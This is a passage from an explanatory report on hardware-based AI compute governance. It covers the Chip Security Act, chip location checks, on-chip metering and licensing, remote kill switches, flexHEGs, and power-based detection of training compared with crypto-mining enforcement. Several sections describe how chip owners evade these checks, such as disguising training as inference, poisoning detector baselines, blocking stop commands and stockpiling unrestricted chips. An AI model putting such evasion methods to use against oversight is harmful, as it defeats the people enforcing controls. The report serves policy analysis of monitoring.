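Fleet Intelligence also can't show who is using a chip over the internet. If a neocloud in Malaysia rented its whole data centre to a Chinese company, every chip would still pass the location check. The customer lists that Nvidia now demands are more relevant to that problem.

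Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers win approval. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require tracking of exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. According to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42–0 in March 2026.

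The most recent detailed text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June 2026 proposal to add the measure to the House defence bill. Negotiators may have changed it since. The June text covers chips and computers in the main export-control entries for AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, along with related entries and similar products. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors, and chips that mainly route network traffic.

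Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could choose among four kinds:

- **Inspection:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- **Certification:** periodic statements by a US-based company, its subsidiary or another trusted organisation that it can account for every chip. A US-based company would also have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
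- **Delay measurement:** timed signals from a trusted landmark server, using secure software.
- **Other methods:** anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Under the bill, Commerce could accept inspections or certification instead of requiring every chip to report its location. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies. A large US cloud company might only have to certify its chips, while a new neocloud in a country with a history of smuggling might have to use timed checks.

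Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report its recommendations to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to finish them and begin requiring the mechanisms. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days. Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms after further studies, and it could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and met other conditions.

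The duty to report diversion has weakened. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the 2025 bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place. A company would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which avoids a report for every network fault but also gives a smuggler time to move the chips.

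The June text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad, and demand the necessary details from anyone involved in the chip's design, sale, physical security or oversight. That wording seems broad enough to include a foreign data-centre landlord.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need 10 more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. A team that small could not inspect many sites itself and would depend heavily on companies' reports.

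The text also states that nothing in the measure directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, while geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The same list protects the chips' cybersecurity and rules out any mandate for location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

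By 4 December 2026, the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, but they had not released the final text. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Faisal. Identifying the country is a modest requirement, and timed checks could often meet it.

### The dispute over feasibility and security

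The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US trade body for chip makers, joined other groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before it passed a law. In March 2026 the SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia belongs to the SIA but was apparently more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

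Foster's account is therefore one side's memory of a private discussion. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it more believable, since a company that thought location checks were impossible would be unlikely to impose the tool on its customers. The SIA still has a point about testing, because nobody has published results from a large system under attack by smugglers. A method that works with cooperative customers might fail against people who can open the chips.

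Another objection is that a tracking function could become a security hole or a means of surveillance. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. If foreign customers distrusted US chips, some might buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to track the hardware.

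Supporters reply that a timed check needs only a small exchange of messages and doesn't have to read the owner's data. CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update would be enough and that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The second claim is too strong, because the clause only says that the bill can't be read as an instruction to require kill switches. It doesn't ban them, and the bill leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact.

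The group also denies that timed checks would create a backdoor, which it describes as hidden, undocumented access to a system. Surveillance would still be a concern, because the June text would let Commerce keep its own record of where exported chips are and who uses them. A foreign bank or ministry could reasonably object to that record even if the timing method were completely secure.

Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections would be "periodic" and need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the visit or hide evidence. The criticism is sensible, and Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations without a change to the bill.

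### What would it add for a private rack at home?

The Chip Security Act would not directly cover a private rack in the United States, because under the June text its requirements do not apply to chips inside the country. Nvidia's new condition covers only neoclouds abroad. To cover domestic racks, Congress would need to pass a broader law, or sellers would have to write location checks into their domestic contracts.

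The table shows what such a check could reveal about a server registered to an office in Ohio.

| What the owner does | What a timed check shows |
|---|---|
| Keeps the server in the office and runs a customer-service chatbot | The chips are in the right area |
| Keeps it there and uses a model to find software flaws | The chips are in the right area |
| Secretly sells it to a company across town | The chips are in the right area |
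| Moves it to another state | Replies from the landmark near the office become too slow |
| Ships it to China | Replies become too slow or stop |
| Disconnects it from the internet | No reply |

The check would be most useful against smuggling. In the Hao Global case, regular checks might have revealed when chips sold to supposed US customers left the country or stopped responding. The bill's domestic exemption leaves this route open, because the chips would need no security mechanism until someone exported them, and a smuggler would be unlikely to add one.

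A domestic location check would also make an ownership register more reliable, because an owner could not easily claim that a server was in Ohio after moving it to Texas. But a sale to a nearby buyer would barely change the server's location, so the register would still depend on someone reporting the new owner.

Offline servers are harder to check. A server that doesn't respond could be broken, in storage, in a smuggler's warehouse or running a model on a closed network. Some owners have good reasons to disconnect. A hospital, for example, may want to protect patient records. A rule could make owners connect their servers for a few minutes each month, but that would weaken the isolation they wanted and still let them run anything between checks.

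CAIS Action Fund's solution for exported chips on isolated networks is on-site audits. An inspector could bring a portable landmark and request signed replies from the chips through a short cable, without an internet connection. The replies would show that the registered chips were in the room, but not what they had been doing. Foster plans a stricter bill that would go beyond locating chips to controlling whether they can run, by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

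## Could a chip limit what its owner runs on it?

A chip could enforce the operating licence that Foster wants if it worked only with a valid permit. Engineers know roughly how to build this, and Intel already sells some processor features in a similar way. It is much harder to make a chip allow one use of a downloaded model and block another, because both uses can involve the same calculations. A new scheme would also not cover chips already sold, many of which could still run models in the 2030s.

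### Counting a chip's work

A meter is a counter inside the chip that records how much work the chip has done. It could count clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor), arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, or energy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip sign each reading with its private key, as in a location check, so that a checker would notice any change to the reading.

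Much of the hardware for metering a chip's use already exists. Samar Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 can count operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, so they aren't built to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A meter for oversight would need stronger protection in both the hardware and the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. It wouldn't need a constant connection, because the owner could send a signed total once a month or an inspector could collect it from an offline server.

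The total shows how busy the chip was but not what it was doing. This suits rules on training, which often start at a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold and the one Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers are both far beyond the reach of a private rack, whose owner could run a dangerous model every day without coming near either.

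### Licences that run out

A renewable licence adds a limit to the meter. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls this "offline licensing". The chip uses up its licence as it works, then slows down or turns off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number.
2. The owner sends the number to the organisation that issues licences.
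3. The issuer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, each controlling something essential, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. One circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

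The licence has to expire because the issuer can't rely on a stop order reaching the chip. The owner controls what information gets to the device and could block the order, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. If the licence needs renewing, the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing it.

The chip doesn't need a live connection, since the owner could carry the random numbers and licences on a storage device. But in Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. If a hospital lost its electricity and internet together, it could not restart its server until it got a new licence some other way, even if it had renewed that morning.

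The issuer would learn that someone was still using the chip, and roughly how much, but not which model it ran. It could require an audit before each renewal to find out more.

A weaker version might work on some existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that modified firmware could make a chip require regular authorisation. The chip's maker would have to help, because many chips accept only firmware the maker has signed. Someone with physical access could also defeat this version more easily than the stronger one. The closest commercial example is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain features of Intel's processors. A licence meant to stop dangerous uses of AI would probably attract more determined attackers than Intel's does.

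Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It is less clear how well the design would hold up against someone with one server and plenty of time.

### Proving which software is running

A chip can already sign a fingerprint of its own firmware, as some location checks require. Workload attestation extends this to the programs the owner loads, so a checker can see whether they match approved software. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

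On an AI server, the approved software could include the model, a filter for dangerous requests and a program that keeps logs. Someone would have to examine this software before approving it, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the right program has loaded, not that its filter works. The owner would need a new approval after updating the software or fine-tuning the model, because both change the fingerprint. The server would need to connect only long enough to send its report.

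Some companies have commercial reasons to develop this technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use protected environments to show users that the companies can't read what users send to certain AI services. Gloria Z argues that regulators could build on these products. The owner of a private rack has less reason to adopt them, because the owner may have no outside users asking for proof.

Two technical problems remain. The largest models don't fit in a single protected environment, so a checker would have to verify all eight chips running Kimi K3 as a group. Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a manufacturer built the hardware as designed, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem.

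The report could protect the owner's privacy by revealing only that the server is running a program from an approved list. But an owner could send that report and then load a different program. As Petrie and Aarne note, protected environments make records harder to falsify but don't stop anyone from using other software.

A meter could help close this gap. If it showed that a server worked for 700 hours in a month while the signed records covered only 450, the owner would have to explain the other 250. Petrie and colleagues call this approach compute accounting. It is more intrusive than a single report because the owner has to account for everything the server does, including work unrelated to AI.

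### Shutting a chip down remotely

An authority could shut down a chip by withholding its next licence or by sending a stop command. Withholding a licence is more reliable but slower. If licences last seven days, an AI system that starts attacking other computers on the first day could continue for six more. One-hour licences would limit the damage, but a fault at the issuer could then stop every licensed chip within an hour.

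Two Princeton students have designed faster methods. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message. The module's cryptographic part would occupy less than one millionth of the chip's area. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second on a modern GPU. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) describes a way to slow a running GPU without stopping it, by reducing the fast memory available to its cores.

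Both students worked with circuit designs rather than finished AI chips. Their results suggest that the extra hardware can be small, but not that it would survive an attack by the chip's owner.

A stop command also has to reach the chip. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences for the AI model to process, but found that statistical analysis could detect them. If the owner disconnected the server from the internet, the command would not arrive. The authority would also need another way to learn which chip to stop, since a shutdown function does not report how the owner is using the chip.

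### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rates the 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- **Currently deployable (levels 7–9):** working prototypes or production systems exist.
- **Near-term (levels 4–6):** the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D (levels 2–3):** the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
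- **Speculative (level 1):** there is no clear way to build it yet.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing through reports to a regulator | Currently deployable |
| Licensing enforced by the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation in a protected environment | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation linked to a renewable licence | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
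| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss progress inside chip companies. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The scale measures how mature a mechanism is, and a mature mechanism can still fail against a skilled attacker. This explains why metering can be rated so low even though the H100 already has counters.

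Ansari divides attackers into companies trying to avoid costs, well-funded non-state groups, and governments. For the first two, defeating the protection only has to cost more than following the rules. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit would be enough for Petrie's design once engineers added the kinds of protection used in bank cards.

Most of the 20 mechanisms were designed with training in mind. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for overseeing the computing power used for inference.

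### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), combines several of these functions. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. The second processor could provide evidence about the chip's use or enforce rules, which authorised parties could update. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

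Chip-level limits could let a hospital run a closed model on its own servers. The developer would send the model encrypted, and it would run only on approved chips with its safeguards switched on. The hospital would keep its patient records private, and the developer would keep control of the weights and safeguards. But the method can't protect weights that anyone can already download and run on other chips.

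Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset" of uses that no authority could later forbid. It could cover any group of chips too small to be very dangerous, or small enough that criminals could easily find similar computing power elsewhere. They consider restrictions on small-scale computing "largely futile". A single eight-chip server might well qualify, so a leading proposal for controlling AI through chips could exempt many private racks by design.

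Progress on building flexHEGs has been limited. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described plans for a proof of concept costing less than $5,000 per unit. According to the forum post *Can hardware save us from software*, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024 and the projects received about $4 million in funding, but flexHEGs were not ready for use and no projects were active when the post was written. One existing prototype uses detailed power measurements to monitor a chip.

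The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has since set up a hardware lab, which expects to release its first design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support proof-of-concept systems later. The 2026 student projects tested individual functions, not a complete flexHEG.

### Why is inference hard to single out?

A large training run is fairly conspicuous. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models may use more than 100,000 H100s. The chips run steadily near their top speed and exchange data in recognisable patterns. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

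Inference on a private rack shows few of these signs. One server may hold the whole model, so most of the traffic between chips stays inside it. If the server produces 10,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, it has to send out only 40 KB per second. One proposal in Ansari's review would limit traffic leaving an approved group of chips to 1 GB per second, which is 25,000 times this server's output.

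The chip's activity also rises and falls with the number of requests, as it does in many other computing tasks. The main calculation, matrix multiplication, is common in scientific and engineering software too.

Even a chip that could reliably recognise inference could not detect what the inference was for. A security team and a criminal could ask the same model to find flaws in the same program, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware cannot distinguish users who want to fix the flaws from those who want to exploit them. Blocking all unlicensed inference would avoid this problem, but a clinic would then need a licence to summarise its notes with AI.

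### How did earlier limits fare?

Nvidia has already tried to make a chip restrict one kind of work. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming GPUs, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia extended the limit, called Lite Hash Rate, to other models that May. The system relied on the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that connects a GPU to the rest of the computer).

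Within weeks of the first launch, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on Ethereum mining from some RTX 3060 cards. By August 2021, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on restricted cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had restored full speed. The limit probably discouraged some miners, but it lasted only about 15 months. Limiting AI would be harder, because Ethereum mining used one known algorithm and inference can take many forms.

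Nvidia has also used contracts to restrict its customers. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its consumer GPU drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing such as cryptocurrency mining. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A contract lets Nvidia act against a customer it catches, but Nvidia needs some other way to find out what its customers are doing.

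In April 2017, a remote-shutdown function caused a scandal for Bitmain, then the largest manufacturer of Bitcoin mining machines. Critics publicised code they had found in its machines, which made them regularly contact a server that could shut them down. They estimated that the code might affect up to 70% of Bitcoin's mining power. Bitmain said it had intended to let owners disable stolen machines but had never finished the feature. It then released firmware without the code.

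The function was insecure as well as undisclosed. The machines did not properly check who sent the command, so an intruder might have been able to shut them down. Owners could also block the function. Bitmain therefore put honest customers at risk without gaining reliable control over anyone else. Later designs such as Petrie's and Forzani's address the weak sender check by using cryptography to verify commands or licences. Owners would still need to know that the function existed and who controlled it.

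### The dispute over backdoors

The Chinese regulator that questioned Nvidia in July 2025 was concerned about the H20, a slower AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China under US export rules. The United States had recently cleared the way for H20 sales to resume. Nvidia denied the claims. Preston's *Nvidia rejects possibility of AI chip backdoor* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also wrote that its GPUs "should not have kill switches and backdoors". 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

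Nvidia has kept monitoring separate from control in its products. Its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, has no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* (2025).

Nvidia has a commercial reason to refuse such limits, because it could lose foreign customers, but the security risk is real. Petrie warns that anyone who stole the issuer's private keys could create unlimited licences, while anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. Backups and separate keys for different batches of chips would reduce these risks.

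Governments could also abuse the system. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that had a built-in way for officials to read private data. An authority that controlled licences could refuse them to a newspaper or a political opponent. The power to disable another country's chips would give the United States leverage that many governments would find unacceptable. Ansari sees this as the main obstacle to remote shutdown.

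Supporters have proposed safeguards such as publishing the designs so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. Someone would still have to dismantle sample chips to check that the manufacturer had followed the designs. David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who originated the flexHEG idea, includes trustworthiness to the owner among its basic requirements. The 2024 flexHEG proposal would let owners review any information before it left the device.

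Chip makers could also build hardware that only provides evidence and cannot stop the chip. This would remove the danger of an abusive shutdown, but regulators would then need another way to enforce their rules.

Several organisations could share control of licensing. Requiring more of them to sign each licence makes false licences harder to create but arbitrary shutdowns easier. If five organisations each held a key and any three could issue a licence, a thief would need three keys to create a false one, and three organisations would have to refuse before an owner lost access. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one organisation could block a renewal.

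A permanent list of allowed uses would protect owners better against abuse, but regulators could not reliably correct a mistake in it, because owners could refuse the update.

Who should have the power to disable a privately owned server depends on the owner's legal rights after the sale, not only on these technical safeguards.

### How long would older chips stay outside the system?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the new hardware. Using data from Epoch AI, they expect older chips to remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work began in January 2027, it would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use, which from the same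 start date would end between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Older chips would remain useful for inference much longer, because their owners don't need to keep up with the leading developers. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, announced in 2022, can hold GLM-5.3 in memory at 4 bits per weight with about 260 GB to spare. If developers keep fitting more capability into smaller models, such a server could run more capable models as it ages.

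Suppose the first restricted chips go on sale between 2028 and 2031, and an AI chip works for five to ten years. The last unrestricted chips, sold just before the change, would stop working roughly between 2033 and 2041. Repairs or light use could make them last longer, while high electricity costs or a lack of software support could lead owners to retire them sooner.

Firmware updates and add-on hardware could bring some older chips into the system earlier, but owners would have to install them. Chip makers could deny repairs or new drivers to anyone who refused. That would put more pressure on a hospital that depends on its warranty than on a criminal who only needs the server to keep running the model it already has.

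Buyers might also stock up on legal, unrestricted chips before the rules took effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists such stockpiles as one way to get around a flexHEG system. The paper deals with powerful clusters, whose chips are hard to collect unnoticed. But someone who wanted only a private rack could get around the rules with a few second-hand chips, as they could with a chip register.

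## What can an electricity meter reveal about AI use?

All AI servers need electricity, including those with older chips that lack built-in limits, and a utility usually meters it. The meter records how much electricity a site uses and when. These readings are a poor way to find a single private server, because many ordinary businesses use as much electricity. In laboratory tests, researchers have used sensors on a chip's power cable to distinguish training from inference, but utilities have no such sensors and no access to the places where they would need to install them.

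### Power, energy and load profiles

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW). Energy is the total electricity it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A server that draws 10 kW for one hour uses 10 kWh.

Older meters kept a running total, which the utility read every month or so. Interval meters record the energy used in each short period, often 15, 30 or 60 minutes. The sequence of readings is the customer's load profile. An office's profile usually rises in the morning and falls in the evening. A server drawing a constant 10 kW adds 2.5 kWh to every 15-minute reading, day and night.

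The meter measures the total electricity used by everything on the customer's side. Software can try to separate that total into individual devices, and Klemenjak and Goldsborough (2016) review this technique for households in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*. *A Comprehensive Review on the NILM Algorithms for Energy Disaggregation* (2021) explains that it works partly by looking for sudden steps in the total. A 10 kW step that lasts for weeks might be an AI server or a shop's new refrigeration. An electric car can draw about as much, but only until its battery is full.

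### How much electricity does an AI server use?

Manufacturers rate a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at 10.2 kW, but real use can be lower. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which such a server peaked at 8.4 kW. At a steady 10 kW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 88,000 kWh. An average US home uses just under 1,047 kWh a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Energy use in a Kuwaiti city fell by over 50%*, so the server would use roughly seven times as much as a home, an amount that would be unremarkable for a restaurant or a workshop.

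Newer chips need more power. *EnergAIzer* (2026) gives maximum ratings of 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 watts for a GB200. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 GPUs, and the GPUs alone can draw about 86 kW. Manufacturers put the whole rack at about 120 to 130 kW, which includes ordinary processors, network switches and losses in power conversion.

Few private owners would run their machines at full power all year, so the table compares constant use with ten busy hours each weekday. Vercellino and colleagues measured an idle H100 at 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its maximum power. The table assumes that the idle server draws 1.5 kW and the idle rack 20 kW, and that a US home uses 12,000 kWh a year.

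| Equipment | Pattern of use | Energy per year | Equivalent in US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip server, 10 kW | Constant | 88,000 kWh | 7 |
| Eight-chip server, 10 kW | Weekday working hours | 35,000 kWh | 3 |
| 72-chip rack, 125 kW | Constant | 1.1 million kWh | 91 |
| 72-chip rack, 125 kW | Weekday working hours | 450,000 kWh | 37 |

A server that answers staff questions during the day would blend into an office's normal pattern of electricity use. One that works through a queue of jobs overnight would stand out more, even if it used less energy in total. The full rack would stand out in a house whatever hours it ran, but less so in a factory.

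The type of work also affects how power use varies over time. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, the power draw of 64 H100s training an image generator swung between about 12 kW and 48 kW as the job moved between phases. When a model serves live users, its power use follows their requests, with quiet periods between bursts. Measurements taken every tenth of a second show these patterns, but a 15-minute reading averages most of them out.

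### Sensors close to the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking 10 million readings per second. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. It could recognise training largely because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model's weights.

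The researchers then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. The fourth, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with decoy inference, was harder to detect, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate was 48% to 88%. Adding a check for the dip in power raised that interval to 98% to 100%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%, but an owner fine-tuning a model once to remove its safeguards might accept the delay.

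A chip's own power readings pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them. An outside probe bypasses that software, but someone has to install the probe and keep the owner from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require continuous monitoring on site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, which checks a chip's activity against what its owner says it does. The inspector records the chip's supply current during its declared work, then looks for current that departs from those recordings. In 23.4 hours of data from one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was too short to establish a reliable rate, but if this one held, each chip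 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year.

The owner could also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to them, the system stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. An inspector would have to supervise the initial recordings closely.

Both studies mainly concern training, whereas most private racks would probably run finished models. Every AI job in Kimpson's test used the same small model design, with 168 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the method would detect an owner swapping one large model for another. More intrusive measurements might detect such a swap. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even users' text. Sensors capable of that would expose the owner's confidential work as well as any misuse.

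### From the chip to the whole building

A large training run also leaves a pattern in a data centre's total electricity consumption. Thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, usually about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method for tracking faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a main training run.

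The data were simulated, with one training run accounting for 90% of the AI load. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements but had to design the inference model themselves. Real data centres may be messier. Bulk inference jobs and a chip's own power controls can produce a rhythm similar to that of training, so a detection wouldn't prove that the owner was training a model.

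The best way to hide a run from this method was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This disguise escaped detection in 73% of five-minute samples, but the method caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small-scale test, training the model equally well with this disguise took 93% more computing.

A meter for this purpose would have to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A 15-minute utility reading is 1,800 times as long and would average about 900 training cycles into one number. The rhythm is also much weaker in small installations. On a single Nvidia A100, which had no other chips to wait for, it changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370.

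| Position of the sensor | Frequency of readings | Test conditions | What the readings distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million per second | One H200 in a laboratory | Training, inference and, in one study, other computing |
| Data centre's power supply | At least 2 per second | Simulated data centre | A dominant training run from inference |
| Customer's utility meter | Often one every 15 to 60 minutes | Field searches for cryptocurrency miners | Unusually high or constant consumption |

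### How did authorities find cryptocurrency miners?

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest field evidence for the last row, because miners also run high-power machines in ordinary buildings. Electricity is one of their main costs, so they have a strong reason to find subsidised power or steal it.

Malaysia has largely searched for crypto miners who steal electricity. Mining is legal there if operators obtain their power properly and pay taxes. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) reports that the national utility had detected 13,827 premises suspected of illegal mining, and had lost more than $1 billion to illegal power use by miners since 2020.

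Many electricity thieves bypass the meter. The Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022) describes 349 machines at five vacant premises, with wiring that bypassed the meters. A utility can still look for such theft by comparing the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with the total recorded by the meters there. If the meters record much less than the utility supplied, someone may be stealing power.

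The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) reports that Malaysian investigators also use drones to look for unexpected heat and handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Residents have complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings played to cover the sound of the machines. Some miners install heat shields or move between empty buildings.

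The search has found a lot of equipment. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) gives the totals up to July. The search can also be quick. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that police raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for about a month. If each machine drew 3 kW, a typical figure, the average site used about 53 kW, about the same as five eight-chip AI servers. But nobody knows how many sites the authorities missed. A Malaysian telecoms expert told DW that the loss estimate covered only premises officials had found and inspected.

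Kuwait is a better test of what a utility can learn from its own consumption data. In 2025 its electricity ministry identified about 100 homes in the Wafra area whose demand was high and barely changed between day and night or between seasons. The Times Kuwait's *Ministry detects cryptocurrency mining activities in 100 homes in Al-Wafra* reports that some used more than 100,000 kWh in March, nearly 20 times as much as their neighbours. That is an average of at least 134 kW, about what a full AI rack draws. The communications regulator helped by tracing internet addresses linked to suspicious activity.

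After the raids, the load on Wafra's main transformer stations fell from 85 to 36 megawatts, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025). The 49-megawatt drop is strong evidence that the authorities found major users, but one hundred homes at 134 kW each would account for only 13 megawatts of it. There may have been more sites, some may have been much larger, or other users may have cut back too.

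The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) explains that Kuwait's miners were exploiting very cheap, subsidised power. This encouraged them to install far more machines than a typical private AI user would need. An eight-chip server running at full load would use about 7,300 kWh a month. In Wafra, where a normal home appears to use around 5,000 kWh a month, adding one would raise a household's consumption to about two and a half times the normal level. That is a much weaker signal than a twentyfold difference.

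Bitcoin mining can survive a national ban, as it did in China. After the government banned mining in 2021, China's reported share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell to zero in July and August, then returned to 22% in September. Such a rapid recovery was unlikely, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), so many miners had probably kept working and temporarily disguised their locations online. Small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity helped them avoid detection.

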